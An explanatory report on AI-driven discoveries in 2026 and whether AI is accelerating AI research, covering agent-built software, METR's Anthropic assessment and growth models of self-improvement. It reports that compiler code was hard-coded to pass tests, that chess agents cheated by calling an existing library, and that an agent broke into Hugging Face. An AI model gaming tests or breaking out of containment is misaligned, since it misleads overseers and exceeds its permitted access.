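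### The Navier–Stokes equations

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI had fully expressed its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts the cost at $15 million.

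The credit was disputed from the start. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described progress he and Alpöge had made on a research programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper with a stronger result, in which a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it.

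### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

The largest early program written by agents was a compiler for the language C. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes assigning the work to 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access. He specified that the compiler should be able to build the Linux operating system and outlined some of the design, but gave no details of how to implement it. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

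Each agent ran in an endless loop. It picked a task, claimed it by creating a small text file, did the work and merged the result with the others' changes. No agent coordinated the rest. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the harness. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks. He also assigned some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicated code.

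Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, each agent had worked on a different failing test. But compiling Linux is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled, and switching more of them to GCC narrowed down which ones. The agents could then work on different bugs again.

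The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It built a working version of Linux for three families of processors, as well as several databases and the game *Doom*. But it had serious defects:

- It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that finish turning code into a program, were still buggy.
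- Even with every optimisation switched on, the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's with none.
- It couldn't build every project, so it was not a full replacement for an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but largely failed because his fixes kept breaking other features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, which is now ten months old. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

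Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). According to skybrian's *The Claude C compiler* (2026), he regards the compiler as a milestone because the AI kept a whole engineering system coherent, but he thinks compilers suit AI unusually well because their structure is so clear. Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment* lists two of his criticisms: the design closely mirrors LLVM and GCC, and parts of the code are hard-coded to pass tests. The agents had no internet access, but Claude had very probably seen the source code of both in training.

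### Chess engines and copying

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, June 2026) tests the suspicion of copying more directly. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex built 34 chess-playing programs in 17 programming languages. The researchers supplied no chess knowledge or guidance on how to write the programs. The agents produced at least one working program in every language, including pure TeX, a typesetting language, and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands.

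Acher and Jézéquel searched for earlier chess programs of similar scope and found none in pure TeX, APL, Icon, Lean or Brainfuck, so an agent working in those languages had no complete program to copy. They also examined the source code and session records, and concluded that the agents had written new code in the mainstream languages too. The programs shared a basic plan, but the agents adapted it to each language and chose different features for different versions.

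This is good evidence against copying code, but not against reusing ideas. The programs share the standard design of a chess program, which people have published and refined for decades. An agent that can implement this design in Brainfuck can use it flexibly, but did not invent it.

Chess also has excellent tests. A program can count all the positions it can reach in a given number of moves and compare the result with published figures, such as 400 after one move by each player. The agents wrote such tests without being asked. They were much worse at estimating how well their programs played. Their estimates were typically 200 to 1,100 Elo points too high, because they ran too few games and allowed too little time for each. A program rated 1,000 points too high would score about 0.3% against an accurately rated opponent with the same rating, instead of the expected 50%. In a few programs,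 the agents cheated by calling an existing chess library.

### Recombination and search

McBurnett hopes the Riemann proof will convince people who still think that AI is "just autocompleting". The new mathematics refutes the simplest version of that view, in which a model can only reproduce or stitch together text it has seen. This was still a reasonable suspicion in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. SoylentNews recounts that the model had only found existing papers. The Jacobian counterexample can't be explained that way, because no existing paper contained one.

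A subtler objection is that models only combine ideas people already had. This seems to fit the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which an OpenAI model proved in October as part of a release of 706 results. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, finds in that proof many things "that people had toyed with" but had never put together. His first impression is that the proof of the full hypothesis is completely different. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, so people can understand some AI proofs, though not yet the one for the full hypothesis.

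But human mathematicians also make many of their discoveries by combining known ideas, as Alpöge set out to do. If a proof that nobody had found in 167 years counts as "recombination", then being able only to recombine ideas is not an important limit.

The phrase "coding tool" is partly right, because a Lean proof is a program and Claude wrote it much as an agent writes other software. But the hard part was finding the right mathematical argument, which programming skill doesn't supply. The phrase fits the C compiler and the chess programs much better.

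Other people explain all these results as massive search on tasks that suit it, and there is a lot of evidence for this. In every main case, checking an answer was quick compared with finding one. According to Head Topics, one checker accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. The models also made an enormous number of attempts, including 650 failed ideas in August and 88 hours of work by 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. The agents that wrote the compiler depended heavily on their tests, and 16 of them made no progress on Linux until Carlini gave them a better one.

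Still, a check can only reject wrong answers, and there are too many possible polynomial maps for blind search to achieve much. The models must have become very good at choosing what to try. The search explanation is therefore compatible with genuine discovery, but it casts doubt on whether the same ability extends to work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers whether the proof could be a sign that superintelligence is close, or whether AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Past expectations are a poor guide, since Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050, and expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Success in mathematics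 is also weak evidence about fields like medicine or materials science, where no software can certify an answer the way Lean certifies a proof.

These cases also differ in how much the AI did alone. Alpöge steered Claude for weeks, Carlini mostly built tests, and Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model. But people chose all the main problems, several from famous lists. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July acted with less supervision. That was one incident in an unusual test, so it doesn't show how agents behave in ordinary use. Some people see the break-in as a sign that AI has crossed a threshold, and others blame poor containment.

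### Whether discovery has sped up overall

If AI can make discoveries regularly, the total number of discoveries should rise. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for such a rise by comparing the pace of discovery in 2026 with earlier years. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit. The table shows how many were disclosed in four widely used sources of software.

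| Source | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

For Firefox and Microsoft, AI is credited with only a small part of the increase, though people may have used it without saying so. The additional flaws also tend to be less serious. Across all software, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. Attacks can come long after disclosure, so growth in exploited vulnerabilities may still catch up.

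METR found some acceleration in mathematics but considered the evidence weak. New preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. A better measure is how many problems people solve from lists drawn up in advance. AI had helped solve three of these in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR's study predates OpenAI's 706 results and the solutions to two Millennium problems, so its cautious conclusion about mathematics is out of date.

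METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where the goal is to make a program or method more efficient. It tracked seven long-running records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best known bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but neither showed a clear change of pace. Stockfish gains about 50 Elo points a year, and METR could attribute none of this to AI.

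This is hard to explain by ease of checking alone. Timing is enough to show that one program trains faster than another, so optimisation should suit AI at least as well as number theory does. The result also complicates the argument that AI research will follow mathematics, because much of AI research consists of making training more efficient. METR suggests that people may have spent far more computing power on finding vulnerabilities, or that optimisation may be harder for language models. METR also finds it plausible that AI companies are finding improvements faster and not publishing them.

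## Records from inside AI companies

If AI companies are improving their systems faster without publishing how, the evidence is in their internal records. The claim that a singularity has begun depends on that evidence more than on any benchmark, because a singularity requires AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers see AI's growing role in the companies' research as a step towards full automation, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

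The companies and their reviewers measure how much code AI writes, how much more each researcher gets done with it, and how fast the models improve. Programming is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so doubling what each researcher gets done would not double the pace of progress.

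### Code at Anthropic

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from a few per cent before the release of Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of work. An agent may write 200 lines where an experienced engineer would write 100. It also makes software so easy to produce that people ask for tools they hardly need. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

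Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code does what an employee asked without needing correction. For the most open-ended requests, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

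Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, so a session with an unnoticed mistake may count as a success. Engineers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise because they have learned what Claude does well. Striking cases like the crashed training jobs are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) warns that reports of what AI contributes to research are biased towards successes.

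### What eight times the code implies

Even a flawed count says something about the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who stresses that some colleagues disagree, starts from a standard economic formula:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If AI helps only with code, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times the research output. If β were a third, output would only double.

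The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but changing this assumption has little effect on the estimated gain in research output. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and writing, researchers would spend much of the time they saved on thinking and writing. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, and the gain would be 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time on code. AI would then need to make coding only about four times as fast to produce the same increase in code, and the gain would be 3.07.

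The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines for a typical task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, suspects that AI code is about 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that much of it has very little value. The table applies Kwa's simplest formula to each view.

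| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Each researcher's output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| The same function takes 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| It takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the remaining code is worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa cites. The gain in overall pace is the gain in researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, assuming the computing power for experiments stays the same. By this rule, each researcher would have to get about 3.5 times as much done for the overall pace to double.

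Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. In April, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. The two statements are compatible, since a 2.5-fold gain in productivity would make research only about 1.7 times as fast.

Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may spend too much of it writing code with agents because it can be fun. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from spring 2026, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic lower, at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. So a gain above twofold for each researcher is plausible, but the code count can't establish it.

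### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal by its own measurements.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

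These figures measure effort rather than results. A researcher who leaves four agents running from nine to five adds four agent-workdays, even if three of the agents achieve nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

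OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed are more informative. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across tasks of different lengths, but agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Agents look much less independent here than on METR's benchmark, where Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in April. Part of the gap is probably real. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test, while a researcher's request may leave out half of what the agent needs to know. But the comparison is imperfect for several reasons:

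- METR timed people on many of its tasks, whereas OpenAI used a classifier, itself an AI agent, to estimate how long a person would take.
- METR's timings come mostly from people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a "four-hour" task at OpenAI may be much harder than a four-hour task at METR.
- OpenAI's data run from January to July, so they include weaker models than the best available by the end of that period.
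- OpenAI could score only tasks with a clear outcome, and researchers chose which tasks to give to agents.
- An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing. The researcher may have changed their mind.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, especially technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Agents now solve technical problems well enough that researchers ask their colleagues for help less often, and one team has stopped holding office hours for such help.

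This could speed up research considerably even if agents need steering on longer tasks, because a blocked experiment can waste days. Computing power would still be a limit. In August, security restrictions cut the number of processors that OpenAI's training research used for Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed capacity, so the researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

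### Choosing what to try

When computing power is scarce, much depends on choosing good experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported back. The eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, each had a limit of 40 hours of chip time.

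Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs ÷ chip time the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

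Doubling the efficiency of a company's experiments helps it about as much as doubling the speed of its chips, so this result is important for AI research. But the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration over the period. Models are rapidly getting faster at matching experts' results, but are improving much more slowly at beating them. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and gave the models the problem and a score to maximise, whereas real researchers often have to find the problem first.

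Anthropic's tests show a similar division. The company asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these figures don't measure how much faster it can train its real models.

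In April, Anthropic let a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Weak supervision usually gives worse results than training the strong model on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

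For another test, Anthropic deliberately selected 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had gone off course. Claude read the work up to each point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It judged Mythos Preview's proposal better 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore good enough to offer a second opinion, but not to replace the researcher.

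Models do worse when they have to choose the subject as well. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper and proposed small follow-up experiments. Most of these were sound, but they usually tested the paper's own claims or extended it in an obvious way, and few opened a new direction. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well models anticipate what researchers later choose to work on. A model could score poorly because its ideas were better than the researchers', so experts also compared AI proposals that matched no later paper with human papers that the models had not anticipated. The experts, who were not told which were which, judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed.

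### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of this directly measures whether AI is improving faster. METR investigated that question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

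The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are growing about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

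This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models.

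Faster progress is not necessarily due to AI. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed other possible explanations for Mythos's strong results. The results might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind, or it might have used unusually large amounts of computing power for training. The later models make a fluke less likely, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Catching up is harder to rule out because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

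Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.18 times its old rate, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

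Staff believe AI helps them much more than this. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates have risen quickly. One earlier system card, which the forum user wunan discusses, gave a median twofold gain for heavy users. In March, the median in a poll of 130 research staff was fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat too high.

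According to Infobae, METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold gain per researcher would mean a pace about 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, which is well above METR's range. Either the staff are overestimating their gains, as METR's developers did, or something other than their own work is holding the company back.

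METR's investigation found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. METR writes in its report, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR of early signs that this could change soon. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the investigation.

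There are two main reasons for caution. First, the index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI has improved fastest, so the acceleration may not extend to broader work. Second, Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the roughly 100 pages METR submitted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others to go faster too. Outsiders can partly check the rise in scores by testing the models once Anthropic releases them, but they can't check the 80% this way because it rests largely on METR's judgement.

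### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

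Anthropic's 80% and DeepMind's 88% are compatible because Claude can write most of the lines in a change that an engineer requested, corrected and reviewed, which DeepMind would count as needing a person. The companies disagree about the pace of progress, but they use different indices and started from different positions. If Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, it would show more acceleration than DeepMind even if AI helped both equally. AI may also have helped Anthropic more.

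In a *Financial Times* interview a month later, by contrast, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of Google's recent models to advances in recursive self-improvement. He said people would continue to oversee the process. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* summarises the interview.

Both statements could be true. METR points out that growth in capabilities is a lagging measure, because it shows up only once a company has a finished model. Work that AI sped up in the summer might therefore have shown up in the November models but not in DeepMind's October index. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, so the October finding is the better evidence because it is based on a measurement.

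### Interests and agreement

Everyone who supplied these records has something to gain from them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and investors like rapid progress. But its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a reason for stronger precautions, which gives it a motive to report less acceleration. KSL reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, so Anthropic's numbers are not always inflated. In May, METR had concluded that the research section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

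OpenAI chose both the research-intern goal and the measurements it used to declare success. But it also published the high rate of human intervention, which makes the achievement look smaller. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement when Google was explaining how it had caught up with its rivals. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google's parent company expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. A self-improving product would help justify that spending. The October finding is more credible because it offered no such advantage.

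METR takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access and free use of their models. It also exists to warn about risks from AI, so a dramatic result brings it attention. But thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result did not simply confirm what the team already believed.

The main estimates are easier to reconcile when arranged by what they measure.

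| What the estimate measures | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Anthropic staff's opinion of their own productivity | October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Anthropic researchers' output, inferred from code | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 times |
| Growth in Anthropic's capabilities, from all causes | October 2026 | About 2 times the earlier rate (1.3 to 3) |
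| Growth in Google DeepMind's capabilities | October 2026 | No significant speed-up |

Most of the differences between the Anthropic figures arise because some measure code, some a researcher's output and some the pace of progress. Kwa's best guess implies that AI made research about 1.7 times as fast, and METR's figures imply about 1.6. The two calculations use largely separate data, but both involve much guesswork and they cover different months, so the close match is partly luck. The staff polls don't match these estimates, and DeepMind's result is a reason not to assume that every leading company has sped up as much.

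To judge whether AI has automated AI research, Todd asked if a laboratory would lose more by giving up AI than by dismissing all its human researchers. On METR's figures, Anthropic would progress nearly 40% more slowly without AI. It would lose far more without its researchers, because AI can't yet do the most important parts of the work alone.

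## Models of whether self-improvement would run away

AI may already make Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, but we can't infer from that whether progress will keep accelerating. People use "recursive self-improvement" for three different things. The first is AI helping people do AI research, which clearly happens now. The second is AI doing the research alone and designing its own successor. Anthropic uses the term this way and says this has not happened yet. The third is each improvement bringing the next one sooner, so that progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, a much stricter use of the phrase than Good's.

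AI progress could keep slowing even if AI did all the research, if discoveries got harder quickly enough. Progress could also become self-sustaining while people still do part of the work. The futurist Ramez Naam sorts self-improvement into five types, from higher productivity to runaway superintelligence. He thinks the industry has made real progress only on the two mildest types, AI helping researchers and strong models training smaller ones.

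### The basic growth model

Most models of the question adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Let A be AI capability and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

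While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI supplies the effort, R grows with A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling of capability needs 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research as the one before. But the AI is twice as capable and does twice as much research in the same time, so the doubling takes 1.74 / 2 = 0.87 times as long. If β is 1.5 instead, each doubling needs 2.83 times as much research and takes 1.41 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

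| | β = 0.8 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10 months | 17 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 4 years |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 23 years |
| All ten together, a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 75 years |

At β = 0.8, the doubling times never add up to more than 7.7 years, however many doublings there are, so capability in the model becomes infinite within eight years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, because growth can become infinite only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In this example, the thirtieth doubling would take less than a week, which is very little time to train and test a large model. Growth could still be faster than exponential for years before it reached such a limit.

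Discoveries get harder in both columns, so that fact alone doesn't rule out runaway growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly 20 times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which makes β about a fifth of λ in the formula. Chip density didn't run away, because denser chips don't add research effort in proportion to their density. The outcome for AI therefore depends heavily on how much research effort better AI adds.

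### Fixed computing power and work that only people can do

Better AI adds less research effort if research also needs something the AI can't supply. Computing power is the main example. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive speeds up progress only about 1.2 times when computing power is limited. A simple formula that fits these numbers is

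R = (AI and human labour)^0.4 × (computing power)^0.6

If computing power stays fixed and AI does all the labour, doubling the labour gives only 1.32 times the research effort. At λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling of capability still needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.32 times as long. With computing power fixed, growth slows instead of running away, even though discoveries get harder at the same rate as before.

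Better AI might also get more from each experiment, as the best models in TasteVal did. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the sceptics' answer that new ideas will still require more and more experiments, even once each is as efficient as possible. Nobody knows how far labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from past spending was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams more chips or staff, or at least ask managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either.

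In reality computing power is not fixed. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This creates another feedback loop, but a slower one, since companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Tasks that AI can't do impose a firmer limit. Suppose such tasks take up 10% of researchers' time and every project needs them. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the same researchers could work at most ten times as fast. Progress would speed up until it approached that limit, then slow down as discoveries got harder.

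A similar limit can arise inside the technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If the part AI can improve uses half the computing power, reducing that to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole process. They expect AI to be much better at improving some parts than others, and therefore to cause "growth spurts" that look like the start of an explosion but then fade.

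### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress

The acceleration sustains itself if the loop's strength is above 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, and they set it at 1 because efficiency and effort both seem to have tripled every year. Past models suggest that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds 6.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

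To test whether productivity rises fast enough per point to reach the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not established that AI made programmers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the 9% estimate is very likely too high.

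Naam reached a more pessimistic result in September 2026. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, a 10% improvement leads to a further improvement of 1% to 2%, then one of less than 0.5%, and the gains soon die out.

Uncertain inputs could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' calculation redone with lower figures for how much AI helps, and with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress they cite, tenfold a year.

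| Gain in research effort over the 16 points | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Loop strength if they improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic staff's own reports) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt's estimate for researchers' productivity) | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 times (Todd's estimate for the overall pace) | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Only the most generous pair of inputs gives a self-sustaining loop, and the more believable productivity figures give results close to Naam's. The right-hand column is probably too high, because research effort has also been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

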